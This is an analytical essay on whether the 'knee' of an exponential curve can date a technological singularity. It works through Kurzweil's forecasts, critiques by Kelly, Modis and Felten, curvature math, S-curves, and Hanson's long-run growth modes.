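# The knee of the exponential curve, and whether a technological singularity can have a date

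## What the knee of the curve and the singularity mean

A technological singularity is a proposed turning point in history that would result from accelerating technology, in most accounts through machines more intelligent than people. The inventor and computer scientist Ray Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the idea, expects it around 2045. He and others who expect a singularity often say that people now live at the "knee" of an exponential curve, the place on a chart where slow growth seems to turn steep. Critics answer that an exponential curve looks the same from every point along it, so people in any century could have drawn a chart with a knee near their own time, and a singularity predicted from that chart would always have seemed close.

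### Exponential growth and the logarithmic plot

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage in every equal stretch of time, whereas linear growth adds a constant amount. The rate of exponential growth can also be stated as a doubling time, which never changes. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, on the blog of Princeton's CITP, the computer scientist Ed Felten gives some everyday examples. A bank account that earns 1 percent a year doubles in about 70 years, and an economy that grows at 3 percent a year doubles in about 23. For computers he uses Moore's law, a rule of thumb he states as a doubling of speed and capacity every 18 months, or 60 percent growth a year. At that pace, computers double 33 times in fifty years, which multiplies their speed and capacity roughly ten billion times. Felten stresses that exponential growth is very common in nature and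 society, and that only the rate sets computing apart.

A quantity that starts at N and has a doubling time T reaches N × 2^(t/T) after a time t. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, uses a parable to show how surprising this growth can be. The owner of a lake watches for lily pads, which double in number every few days. For months he sees only tiny patches. He goes on holiday when less than 1 percent of the water is covered, and returns a few weeks and seven doublings later to a covered lake and dead fish. The table tracks the pads from the point where they cover 1/128 of the surface.

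| Doublings since the owner left | Share of the lake covered | Share added by the latest doubling | Height on a logarithmic plot, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.8% | 1 |
| 2 | 3.1% | 1.6% | 2 |
| 3 | 6.3% | 3.1% | 3 |
| 4 | 12.5% | 6.3% | 4 |
| 5 | 25% | 12.5% | 5 |
| 6 | 50% | 25% | 6 |
| 7 | 100% | 50% | 7 |

Suppose the owner draws the covered share on an ordinary chart ten centimetres tall. The first four points all lie within about six millimetres of the bottom, and the last doubling takes up the top half of the chart. Growth appears to take off around the fourth or fifth doubling. On a logarithmic plot, where equal vertical steps stand for equal multiplications, each doubling climbs one step and the points lie on a straight line, because the pads kept doubling at the same rate throughout.

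A logarithmic plot also makes departures from exponential growth easy to see. If the line bends upward, the percentage growth rate is rising and the doubling time is shrinking, which is called superexponential growth. If it bends downward, the percentage rate is falling, as it does on an S-curve, which starts almost exponentially and levels off at a ceiling. The lily pads' growth must eventually slow because they run out of water to cover.

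Kurzweil uses logarithmic plots for much of his evidence. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), his plot of the computing power that a constant dollar buys is a roughly straight line from 1939 to 2023. He says that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing when he was writing the book as when his 2005 book appeared. That is between 13 and 14 doublings in about eighteen years, or one about every sixteen months, which matches the doubling time he gives elsewhere in the 2024 book.

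### What Kurzweil means by the knee

In the first chapter of the 2005 book, Kurzweil defines the knee of the curve as "the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable" and writes that the trend turns explosive shortly afterward. His chart, drawn on linear axes, shows a straight line and an exponential curve that start out together, before the curve rises steeply past a label reading "Knee of curve". Time runs from 0 to 10 and technological capability from 0 to 160, both without units. The definition also doesn't include a height or growth rate that a reader could use to determine when the stage has arrived.

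He nevertheless places his own time at the knee, writing in 2005 that two trends were beginning to reach it. One was the rate of "paradigm shift", his term for the rate at which people replace one fundamental technical approach with another, which he estimated was doubling every decade. The other was the capacity of information technology, which he estimated was doubling about every year. He thus had both trends reaching the knee at the same time, although one doubles ten times as fast as the other. He concluded from the slower trend that the twentieth century had achieved about twenty years of progress at the pace of the year 2000, and that the twenty-first would achieve on the order of 20,000.

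Kurzweil places earlier generations before the knee, on the flat part of the curve. He argues that exponential trends existed a thousand years ago but were so slow that nobody could see them, so people were right to expect the future to resemble the present. He thinks it is a mistake to expect this now. He calls this the "intuitive linear" view and blames it for most bad long-range forecasts. Even scientists who know their fields well make such forecasts, he says, because a short enough piece of an exponential curve looks straight.

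Kurzweil wrote in 2024 that in the early 2020s "we entered the sharply steepening part of the exponential curve", and that the transition whose early stages he had announced in 2005 was now entering its culmination. A sympathetic reader will take the two statements as describing successive points on one curve, first the start of the bend and then the steep part, but a critic will notice that both books place the important part of the curve at their own date of publication.

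### Where the word singularity comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined. For example, 1/x is undefined when x is zero, and it grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where density in theory becomes infinite. The term "technological singularity", for an event in human history, draws on both uses.

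Kurzweil traces the historical use of the word to the mathematician John von Neumann, but the evidence is second-hand. In a memoir, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam did not put the remark in quotation marks or say which of them chose the word, though later writers, including Kurzweil, print it as von Neumann's own. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician Irving John Good proposed a mechanism. A machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more likely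 than not that people would build such a machine before the twentieth century ended. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge combined the word and the mechanism in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He called the creation of greater-than-human intelligence a singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded", and he expected it within thirty years. In a set of questions and answers about his 2005 book, Kurzweil set the date at 2045, when he said the machine intelligence created in that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing.

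These writers did not all mean the same event. Vinge remarked that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary technical progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity. Vinge also acknowledged the writer Charles Platt's point that enthusiasts for artificial intelligence had been making claims like Vinge's for thirty years. Anyone can repeat the forecast "within thirty years" in any year without ever being wrong, so Vinge gave specific years, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

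Kurzweil's singularity does not require anything to become infinite. An exponential has a finite value at every date, as he says in both books, and in 2024 he called the word "singularity" a metaphor for a change too radical for people to comprehend with their present intelligence. According to Felten, a literal singularity would require machine intelligence to grow faster than any exponential, with a doubling time that shrinks to zero, and he knows of no theoretical reason to expect that. Some equations do behave this way. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues used one to model world population, and it reached infinity on 13 November 2026.

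### The critics' argument in five steps

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, made much of the case against the knee in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his site The Technium. The steps of the argument are as follows.

1. Technology grows exponentially. The critics take this premise from the people they are criticising. Kelly credits Kurzweil with having demonstrated exponential acceleration across most kinds of innovation that information drives.

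2. An exponential looks the same from every point. If an observer moves along the curve by one doubling time, every height doubles, and a chart with its vertical scale halved gives back the old picture. Kevin Kenny, a reader who commented under Felten's post, made the same observation about an exponential with a given time constant.

3. So every observer sees a knee near the present. Anyone who draws the curve up to their own date on ordinary axes gets a long flat stretch and a steep end. Kelly imagines Benjamin Franklin charting progress in 1800 (ten years after his death, as it happens) and concluding that the singularity was about to arrive.

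4. So the appearance of a knee is no evidence that the present is special. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. If observers in ordinary times and observers in extraordinary times all see a knee, then seeing one should leave a person's opinion about which kind of time it is where it was.

5. So a singularity inferred from that appearance has no date. The inference gives the answer "soon" in 1800 and in 2005, and Kelly expects charts in the year 3006 to give it again. He calls the singularity "a traveling mirage that moves along with us".

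A person can accept all five steps and still expect, for reasons other than the shape of the curve, that machines will outthink people by 2045. Kelly also has doubts about the machines themselves. He suggests, for instance, that a mind able to build its equal might be unable to build its superior. The five steps do not depend on these doubts.

Steps 1 and 5 are the most disputed. Step 1 says that technology grows exponentially. Some people think the growth will turn out slower. Kenny, in the same comment, warned that many natural processes that look exponential are really S-curves, and that it is almost impossible to tell where the slowdown will begin until it is close. Others think that long-run growth has been faster than exponential. Felten had written that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows superexponentially, and the researcher Paul Christiano replied beneath the post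 that almost every measure of human output has done so over a long enough period. He said that population growth had risen from 0.001 percent a year to 0.01, then 0.1 and then 1, which cut the doubling time from about 70,000 years to about 70. Christiano did not expect growth rates to keep rising forever, and granted that output had grown roughly exponentially since 1950. Kurzweil himself claims that information technology grows faster than exponentially, with a "second level" at which the rate of growth also grows, because cheaper technology attracts more investment. The dispute affects the rest of the argument because a curve whose doubling time changes does not look the same from every point.

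Step 5 raises the question of whether anyone really gets a date from the look of the curve. One can also get a date by fixing a threshold in advance and calculating when a growing quantity will cross it. In the questions and answers, Kurzweil put the computing power needed to match a human brain at about 10 quadrillion calculations per second. Supercomputers had already reached a hundredth of that. A hundredfold increase takes between six and seven doublings, so one can turn the gap into a year by using the doubling time, and he expected the crossing around 2010. His 2045 date comes from a similar calculation with a much higher threshold. According to AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he rules out the early 2030s because machine intelligence will not yet have expanded human capability profoundly enough, and settles on the mid-2040s because of the billionfold figure. Kelly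 acknowledges this in his own essay, where he describes Kurzweil's date as the result of a crude comparison between neurons and transistors. Yet in the first chapter of the 2005 book, Kurzweil also describes the singularity as "the nearly vertical phase of exponential growth", and where a curve looks nearly vertical depends on how one draws the chart.

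## Why an exponential curve has no knee

The second step of the critics' argument, that an exponential looks the same from every point, has a short proof. A quantity that starts at N and doubles every T years equals N × 2^(t/T) after t years. After s more years it equals N × 2^((t+s)/T), which is 2^(s/T) times as large. This factor does not depend on t, so every height on the curve is multiplied by the same number. An observer who waits s years and shrinks the vertical scale by that number sees exactly the same curve as before. Among smooth rising curves, only exponentials have this property.

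If a quantity doubles every ten years and the top edge of its chart is at the latest value, the curve is at half the chart's height ten years before the right edge and at a quarter twenty years before. It passes a tenth of the height 10 × log₂(10), or about 33, years before the edge. These intervals are the same whatever year the chart ends.

| Last year on the chart | Curve passes 1% of the height | Curve passes 10% | Curve passes 50% |
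|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1834 | 1867 | 1890 |
| 2000 | 1934 | 1967 | 1990 |
| 2026 | 1960 | 1993 | 2016 |

Someone who takes the 10% level for the knee will therefore date it to 1867, 1967 or 1993, depending only on when they draw the chart. The rise that looked steep on a chart drawn in 1900 is too small to see on one drawn in 2026, because the quantity grew about 6,200-fold in between. If the later chart is ten centimetres tall, everything up to 1900 lies within two hundredths of a millimetre of the bottom.

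An exponential has a natural length of time, its doubling time, so calling it "scale-free", as people sometimes do, is slightly too strong. A chart that covers a single doubling shows a nearly straight line, while one that covers twenty shows a long flat stretch and then a spike. But an exponential has no natural height or date, and a knee would need at least one of them.

### The point of greatest curvature

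Engineers look for knees in many kinds of curve, and some of those knees mark a real change. A knee in the plot of a lithium-ion battery's fading capacity hints that the cell is nearing the end of its life, according to *Deep Learning Approach for Knee Point Detection on Noisy Data* (2024). *On a Notion of Outliers Based on Ratios of Order Statistics* (2022) notes that a knee has no agreed definition, but that most work on the subject uses the point of greatest curvature. Curvature measures how sharply a line turns, so a small circle has more of it than a large one. The point of greatest curvature is the best candidate for a knee that does not depend on visual judgment, so the next step is to find where it falls on an exponential.

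Suppose a square chart of an exponential curve covers W years and runs from zero to a height H. Let k be the continuous growth rate, which is 0.693 divided by the doubling time, and let Y be the curve's height as a fraction of H.

1. An exponential's slope is proportional to its height. Measured on the page, the slope is kW × Y, and the slope itself changes at the rate (kW)² × Y.
2. The standard formula for curvature divides that second quantity by (1 + slope²)^(3/2), which gives (kW)²Y / (1 + (kW)²Y²)^(3/2).
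3. This is small on the left of the chart, where the curve is nearly flat, and small again on the right, where the curve is steep but nearly straight. It peaks in between, where 2(kW)²Y² = 1.
4. The sharpest bend therefore lies at Y = 1/(√2·kW), which is a height of H/(√2·k·W).

The drawn curve always has a slope of 1/√2 at its sharpest bend, which is an angle of about 35 degrees. On a chart that covers ten doublings, the bend is at 10% of the chart's height. Its position depends on H and W, which are both properties of the chart. In the next table, the doubling time is still ten years and every chart ends in 2026, but the charts start in different years.

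| First year on the chart | Doublings covered | Height of the sharpest bend | Year of the sharpest bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 5 | 20% | 2003 |
| 1926 | 10 | 10% | 1993 |
| 1826 | 20 | 5% | 1983 |
| 1626 | 40 | 3% | 1973 |

Each time the chart covers twice as many years, the sharpest bend moves one doubling time earlier. Printing the chart at half the height and the same width moves the bend one doubling time later. If the chart covers less than about one doubling, the bend lies beyond the right edge.

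The formula also gives a way to check Kurzweil's statement that two trends, one doubling every decade and the other about every year, were reaching the knee in 2005. On square charts of the fifty years to 2005, the slower trend bends most sharply in 1982 and the faster one in 1999. By this definition, the trends passed their knees seventeen years apart, both before he published the book.

Another definition of the knee does not depend on the units or the shape of the page, but it still depends on where the chart starts and ends. *PyelogP* (2026), which describes software for estimating the greatest pressure a clay has borne, joins the two ends of the curve with a straight line and takes the knee to be the point farthest from it. The curve runs parallel to the line at that point, and stretching an axis keeps parallel lines parallel, so the knee stays at the same point on the curve. For an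 exponential plotted over ten doublings, the knee comes at 14% of the height and, in the running example, 28 years before the right edge. A chart ending in 1900 therefore puts the knee in 1872, and one ending in 2026 puts it in 1998. The two definitions can also disagree on real data, as they do substantially for a silty clay from the Beaufort Sea.

The same property of exponentials rules out any definition of a knee that uses only the curve's shape, and not the edges of the chart or the units of height. Suppose such a definition picked out one point on a curve that doubles every ten years. Moving ten years along the curve and halving all the heights gives an identical curve, so the definition must also pick out the point ten years later. The same argument works for any other number of years, with the heights rescaled to match, so the definition must pick out either every point or none.

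The proof has one exception, which arises when there is a reason to measure height in a particular unit. For example, a graph could show how many years one person would need to read everything a scientific field has published, plotted against the calendar year. Both axes are in years, so a slope of 1 marks the date when the field begins to publish more than a year's reading every year and that person can no longer keep up. This is a real turning point, but its date depends on the reader's speed, a standard that comes from outside the curve. Someone who reads twice as fast would reach it one doubling time later. Kurzweil defends the knee by arguing that a trend can reach levels at which it transforms society, which also relies on an outside standard.

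### The critics' charts

Bloggers were making the objection by September 2005, just after Kurzweil's book came out. One noted that if you plot the curve again five years later, the apparent knee also moves forward five years, as follows from the algebra. *Kurzweil @ Microsoft* (2005), a blog post about a talk he gave that autumn, reports him saying that people often don't see exponential growth until a "knee point". The blogger placed this point at about 9 on the horizontal axis of an illustrative chart, then plotted the same data over a shorter time to show how people living through exponential growth could doubt that it exists. The two charts illustrate the effect of W in the formula.

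Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster whose data Kurzweil had used, plotted a single exponential function on four charts with different vertical scales in *The Singularity Myth* (2006). On the first chart, a reader might reasonably put the knee at time 70. As Modis enlarged the vertical scale, the knee moved down the curve, reaching time 7 on the fourth chart. He attributed the problem to the word "explosive", which Kurzweil uses to describe growth after the knee. Whether growth counts as explosive depends on the observer, and Modis concluded that a knee can only be a level that most observers agree to call high.

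Kelly applied the same reasoning to the singularity. In The Technium, he answers people who define it as the near-vertical part of an exponential on a linear chart by saying that they will find such a part at any end point they choose. He calls the slope there infinite, but an exponential never becomes vertical. On a square chart covering ten doublings, the curve climbs at 82 degrees at the right-hand end. His conclusion still holds, because that angle is the same whether the chart ends in 1900 or in 2026.

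Kelly's essay also reproduces a set of pictures by Philip Winston from the post *The Singularity is Always Steep*. In the first picture, the curve of progress rises almost vertically thirty years ahead. Winston then extends the curve by ten years, and by ten more, rescaling each time. With each extension, the part that was almost vertical flattens and a new steep part appears at the edge. The last picture uses a logarithmic scale, and the steep part disappears. How quickly the old steep part flattens depends on the doubling time. With a doubling time of one year, a ten-year extension leaves the former end of the curve at a thousandth of the new height, where it looks flat. With a doubling time of ten years, the former end is still at half the new height and climbs at 74 degrees, so it would take several decades to flatten out.

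All of these demonstrations assume that the exponential continues unchanged. A reader of Kelly's essay on Substack pointed out that a phase transition, such as water freezing, changes the rules of a system and can happen suddenly while the underlying quantity changes smoothly. In a reply, someone who appears to be Kelly agreed, admitted conflating the two ideas, and said that such a transition could come any day. The smooth curve can't be used to predict when one will happen or to rule one out.

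### Modis and the ceiling of the S-curve

Modis thinks the exponential is the wrong curve because every real process of growth follows an S-curve, whose early part people mistake for an exponential. An S-curve with ceiling M and midpoint m has height M / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))) at time t. Its percentage growth rate starts at k and falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling reached, so it is k/2 at half the ceiling.

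Jin (2026), in *Logistic vegetation trajectories and their implications for land surface phenology*, works out the landmarks of a logistic curve for satellite records of plants turning green in spring. Growth is fastest at 50% of the ceiling. The speed of growth increases most rapidly at 21%, and the acceleration increases most rapidly at 9.2%, a level that researchers use to date the start of the growing season. Stretching either axis does not change these percentages. An exponential has no such landmarks, because its speed, its acceleration and all further rates of change are themselves exponentials, which never reach a maximum. Jin also confirms that exact curvature is a poor guide even for a logistic curve, since the early landmark based on it falls from 9.2% to 2.9% of the ceiling when the slope scale grows a thousandfold.

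Modis used the ceiling and Kurzweil's own idea of a knee to argue against him. He asked how far above us the ceiling would be if we were at the knee of a curve that will eventually level off. To estimate this, he used cases where he thought he knew the levels of both the knee and the ceiling. He revised the estimates in a later chapter, *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012).

| Process | Where Modis puts the knee | Share of the ceiling, 2006 | Share of the ceiling, 2012 |
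|---|---|---|---|
| World population | About 1950, at 2.5 billion people | 28% | – |
| World population | The start of the "population explosion" in the West | 8% | 8% |
| US oil production, cumulative | Early twentieth century | 10% | 7% |
| Transistors per chip | The time of writing | 3% | 12.5% |

From the first set, Modis inferred that growth after the knee is a factor of about 30, and certainly less than 100. Kurzweil's chart of supercomputers reaches 6 × 10²³ operations per second in 2045, and from this Modis put the final ceiling below 10²⁵. (A full hundredfold would give 6 × 10²⁵.) Kurzweil had forecast 10⁵⁰ and beyond. In 2012 Modis narrowed the factor to between 7 and 14. He set the upper limit on the knee at the point where the S-curve reaches 13% of its ceiling, because the exponential is then 15% above it and nobody could confuse the two after that. For the lower limit he used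 a rule of thumb that a process that has completed less than a tenth of its growth is too small to affect society seriously, much as a seedling is still small enough for rabbits to eat.

Modis too must choose the knee by judgment, a weakness in his argument that he partly acknowledges. For world population, two defensible choices give shares of the ceiling that differ by a factor of three and a half. Shares of around a tenth are also to be expected whatever the process, because his charts have the ceiling near the top, and people tend to see the bend at around a tenth of the height on a chart of several doublings. Someone who had not yet seen the ceiling would choose a different knee. The 2006 paper also applies the hundredfold limit from two different starting points. In one place Modis accepts Kurzweil's claim that the knee is now, and in another he treats 2045 as the "ultimate" knee. For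 a quantity that doubles every year, the two resulting ceilings are about a trillionfold apart.

The limit has proved inaccurate where we can check it. Kurzweil placed information technology at its knee in 2005. By his own count, the computing power a dollar buys had grown about 11,200-fold by the time of his 2024 book. At the doubling time he gives, the increase passed a hundredfold in about 2014.

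Transistor counts have also passed a predicted ceiling. In 2006 Modis predicted that they would grow less than 32-fold from the chips of the day, based on a remark by Gordon Moore, for whom Moore's law is named, that five more generations remained. In 2012 he predicted at most an eightfold increase. The largest processors had about 3,500 transistors in 1972, so doubling every two years would have brought them to about 3.7 billion in 2012, which puts his second ceiling near 29 billion. The same rule gives 117 billion for 2022, and a processor of that year had 114 billion, split between two joined chips that each exceeded the ceiling.

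Modis fitted an S-curve to twentieth-century data on world population and got a ceiling of nine billion, which the population has not yet reached. In the 2012 chapter, he also fitted an S-curve to population since the time of Christ, and this one levels off at 1.75 trillion people, give or take 75%. The two ceilings differ by a factor of nearly two hundred. (He says that the larger curve is 23% complete, but six billion people, roughly the population in 2000, would be about a third of 1% of 1.75 trillion.) He suggests that the nine-billion curve may be one of a series of successive S-curves that add up to the larger one. If so, an observer who knows that growth follows an S-curve still has to work out which one.

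Kurzweil made much the same point about computing in a reply published with Modis's chapter. He agreed that any particular technology follows an S-curve and said his book had argued this. But when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, they moved to transistors and later to integrated circuits, so calculations per second per dollar kept growing exponentially throughout. He dismissed population and car accidents as irrelevant because they are not information technologies, and said the physics of computation leaves room for improvement by a factor of trillions.

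Modis had answered in advance that a series of S-curves is itself bounded by a larger S-curve. His example was the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four phases over three centuries. He also expected people to stop wanting more computing power long before it reached its physical limits, just as they no longer ask for thinner pocket calculators. The two men agree that growth will end, but disagree by many orders of magnitude about where. Physical limits determine how much improvement is possible, but engineers may achieve less, or buyers may not pay for all of it. Vinge, commenting on the same chapter, thought the critical question was how much computation and software superhuman intelligence requires, and whether progress will get that far. Progress could reach that point before it levels off.

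### Why the ceiling is hard to see in advance

The formula for the S-curve explains why early data reveal so little about its ceiling. Suppose a quantity doubles every 24 months at first. When it reaches 1% of its ceiling, its percentage growth rate has dropped by 1%, and the doubling time has lengthened to 24.2 months. Nobody could find that difference in ordinary data, yet the midpoint is only about thirteen years away. At 10% of the ceiling, the doubling time is still only 26.7 months. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* (a sigmoid is an S-curve) attributes the difficulty to a damping force that may be invisible in the early data. A forecaster has to estimate its strength from other knowledge.

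In *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, Crozier says that estimating an S-curve's final level requires information specific to the application, and recommends leaving the modelling to people who know the field. A commenter under *all exponentials are eventually s curves* finds the width of the curve, the time it takes to climb from 1% to 99%, much easier to guess than its midpoint or maximum, because the width depends on such things as how existing institutions are run.

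The early part of an S-curve is hard to date even when the data cover the whole curve. Jin generated artificial S-curves, added noise and fitted two models to each, for 4,800 fits in all. In one of the harder cases, with lopsided curves and sparse data, fitting a symmetrical S-curve misplaced the date when the curve reached 10% of its ceiling by an average of 15 days, in a record of about 200 days. A more flexible model cut this bias to 5 days but raised the typical error from 16 days to 22. The landmark falls at 9.2% of the ceiling only on symmetrical curves. On the lopsided curves Jin examined, it lay anywhere from 3% to 29%, so an observer who found it would still need to know the curve's shape to work out how much growth remained.

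In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, but objects to people treating that general truth as a forecast. His example of flattening is the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of engine and stopped at about 3,500 km/h, when nobody had enough reason to pay for a better technology. He also lists forecasts that expected a slowdown too early. United Nations demographers kept predicting that falling birth rates were about to level off, but the rates kept falling. Forecasts of solar power repeatedly showed new installations levelling off, while actual deployment kept growing at the same rate. He gives first place in his list to an S-curve that a team from Wharton fitted to AI progress in early 2026. These examples show that competent people can expect a slowdown for years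 before it comes, but he chose them to make a point, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail.

Alexander recommends Lindy's law to someone who knows nothing about the process behind a trend. Under this rule, a thing will probably last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019, so it was seven years old when he wrote and might be expected to last another seven. He puts the chance that it ends within two years at 22%. This figure follows if a trend that has lasted seven years has a 7/x chance of lasting x years in total, since its chance of reaching nine years is then 7/9, or 78%. On that assumption, the median remaining life is seven years, but the average is infinite because a few trends last extremely long.

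Lindy's law assumes that the observer arrives at a random moment in the life of the trend. This may be wrong if people only start to argue about a trend once it has grown impressive, when more of its life may already be over. The rule also gives no fixed end date. Someone who uses it in 2026 expects the trend to last until 2033, but if the trend is still going in 2033, they will expect it to last until 2047. The expected end moves further away as time passes, much as the knee of an exponential moves along with the observer. Alexander offers the rule only as a default, and prefers a model of the process wherever someone has one. With airspeed, he says, a good engineer could have worked out the top speed of a ramjet, and a good economist could have seen that no country would pay for whatever came next.

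## How human timescales make one part of the curve look steep

People live for about eighty years, work for about forty and budget by the year. How steep exponential growth feels to them depends on how many times the curve doubles within these periods.

### Growth within one lifetime

Suppose a quantity doubles every ten years and a person lives for eighty. The quantity doubles eight times during that life, so it is 2⁸, or 256, times as large at the end as at the beginning. This means that 255/256, or 99.6 percent, of all the growth up to the person's death happened during their life. The same is true for someone who lived from 1720 to 1800 and someone who lived from 1946 to 2026, so each of them could conclude that nearly all the growth had happened in their own time.

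With a doubling time of a thousand years, the same life contains less than a tenth of a doubling, and the quantity grows by about 6 percent. For a life of L years and a doubling time of T years, the share of all growth to date that falls within the life is 1 − 2^(−L/T). This share is one half when the doubling time equals the lifetime, and it shrinks towards zero as the doubling time increases.

The third step of the critics' argument, that every observer sees a knee near the present, therefore holds when distance is measured in doublings, but holds in years only if the quantity doubles quickly compared with a lifetime. A person who charted ten doublings of a thousand years each would still see the usual bend, but the chart would need ten thousand years of records, and the bend would be sharpest about 3,300 years before the right-hand edge.

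### How fast the economy grew in earlier eras

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson estimated how quickly world product, the total value of everything people produce, has doubled since two million BC. Nobody recorded output for most of that span, so the economic historian Brad De Long had inferred it from population estimates, reasoning that consumption per person stayed roughly constant for a long time. Hanson replaced the earliest population figures with newer ones based partly on genetic evidence. He then fitted the resulting 54 data points, with an average error of 1.8 percent, to a sum of four exponentials, each of which dominates until a faster one overtakes it. The last two columns of the table apply his doubling times to an eighty-year life.

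| Growth mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Growth in an 80-year life | Share of all growth to date within that life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 7% | 6% |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 2.6-fold | 62% |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 40-fold | 98% |

Hanson found no natural interpretation for the unnamed mode, which seems to be included to make the transition from farming to industry gradual enough. In this model, the farming era lasted about 6,400 years and included seven and a half doublings, so a person who lives through eight ten-year doublings sees more proportional growth than occurred in the whole farming era.

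The conclusion about lifetimes holds even if the rough early figures are inaccurate. Suppose De Long's figure for the start of a 1,500-year stretch of the farming era is wrong by up to a factor of 1.5 in either direction. The doubling time could then be anywhere from about 640 to 1,300 years, and growth within a lifetime anywhere from 4 to 9 percent. A farmer would have struggled to notice even 9 percent growth among famines, plagues and good harvests. Hanson's smooth curves also miss fluctuations that lasted 500 to 1,500 years, so many farmers must have lived through long stagnation or decline.

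"Always" is thus wrong for nearly all of history. By Hanson's dates, which cover two million years, only people born in about the last three hundred could see world product double within a lifetime. Benjamin Franklin, whom Kelly imagines charting progress in 1800, is a borderline case. Hanson puts the doubling time of world product in 1750 at around a century, so it did not quite double during Franklin's 84 years. A chart of the number of scientific journals would have been much steeper. That number doubled about every 30 years from 1650 to 1750 and about every 15 years after that, so it grew about seventeenfold between his birth and his death.

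The critics can accept this correction and keep most of their argument. They need only a series of generations who could all have seen a knee and announced a singularity, and the journals provide one from the middle of the eighteenth century onwards. An observer who sees a steep curve can tell that the industrial period has begun, but not whether they live near its start or its end.

Kurzweil says that exponential trends a thousand years ago were too slow for anyone to see. But on a single exponential, a medieval observer would have lived through the same 256-fold growth as a modern one, though of a much smaller quantity. He could mean that the level was too low to matter, in which case whether people notice growth depends on the level, or that the doubling time used to be longer. Hanson's figures support the second reading, but then the long-run curve is not an exponential.

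Hanson also asked whether a still faster mode could follow. Cold Takes' *a note on historical economic growth* describes his paper as the main attempt to explore that question. He prefers a second version of the model, which combines three exponentials and lets each new mode either complement or replace the old one. In this version, farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry, with a fundamental doubling time of 6.3 years, grew about 140 times as fast as farming. If the next mode sped up by a similar factor, its doubling time would be between one and two and a half weeks. At 2.3 weeks, the economy would grow nearly seven-million-fold in a year. Growth would still be an ordinary exponential, but a year would be far too long a planning period.

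Hanson concluded that his timing estimates seem less reliable than his estimates of growth rates. Depending on the version of the model and on which earlier mode he takes as the guide, he gets a next transition anywhere from 1963 to 2162. He tested both versions on data up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials predicted 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold, mainly because it put the industrial transition in 2060 instead of 2020. That version also implies that growth should have been speeding up in the years since he wrote, but world output has grown by roughly 3 percent a year, a doubling time of twenty years or more. Hanson became more cautious within months: in May 2000 he wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within the next century, but in his December abstract he wrote only that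 the evidence "weakly suggests" that a new mode might appear.

### Twenty thousand years of progress in a century

Kurzweil's forecast of 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century also depends on a human duration, the century. He had already made this forecast in *The Singularity*, a talk for the website Edge from about 2001. The forecast is easy to check using his own assumption that the rate of progress doubles every decade.

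1. Take the rate of progress in the year 2000 as one year of progress per year. The rate is 2 in 2010, 4 in 2020 and 1,024 in 2100.
2. Count each decade at the rate it reaches at its end. The total is 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years.
3. Let the rate rise continuously within each decade instead. The total is (10 / 0.693) × (1,024 − 1), or about 14,800 years.

Kurzweil's figure evidently comes from the first way of counting, which overstates the total by more than a third. The same method gives twenty years for the whole twentieth century, the figure in his 2005 book, although he says 25 in the talk. The choice of method hardly affects the claim, since the twenty-first century is 1,024 times as productive as the twentieth under either one.

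But if the rate has always doubled every ten years, the ratio is the same for any two neighbouring centuries. The next table is based on this assumption and uses each decade's final rate for the whole decade.

| Century | Progress at the pace of the year 2000 |
|---|---|
| Eighteenth | 10 minutes |
| Nineteenth | 7 days |
| Twentieth | 20 years |
| Twenty-first | 20,460 years |
| Twenty-second | 21 million years |

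A forecaster in 1900 could have said that the past century amounted to twenty years of progress at the current pace and that the next would bring 20,000. The second figure is large because the rate is assumed to double ten times in a century, so it would be just as large at any date. The table also makes it hard to believe that this assumption holds far into the past. By its figures, the railway, the telegraph and the electric light amount to a week's work at the pace of 2000. Kurzweil could answer that the rate doubled more slowly before the twentieth century, but he would again be giving up the single exponential.

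In the talk, Kurzweil also expected the next 25 years to bring four times the progress of the twentieth century. Those 25 years have now passed, and for him to be right, they would have to contain four times the change that took people from horse-drawn cabs to the internet. That seems very unlikely, but nobody can strictly refute it, because he gives no unit for measuring progress.

Readers can also mistake a steady doubling of the rate of progress for a stronger claim, that each batch of progress takes half as long as the one before. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil predicts another twenty years' worth of progress in fourteen years and the same amount again in seven. *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, an online appendix to a book, continues the halving for fifteen steps and arrives at a twentieth century's worth of change every eight hours within about 28 years. If the rate doubles every decade,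 however, the first two batches take 12.5 and 6.6 years, close to Kurzweil's numbers, but the next two take 4.5 and 3.4, and the fifteenth still takes about eleven months. Intervals that keep halving belong to a different curve, which goes to infinity at a fixed date. The appendix therefore refutes something Kurzweil's stated assumption doesn't imply, though its broader objection, that no physical process goes on doubling forever, applies to both curves.

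### Kurzweil's answer about levels

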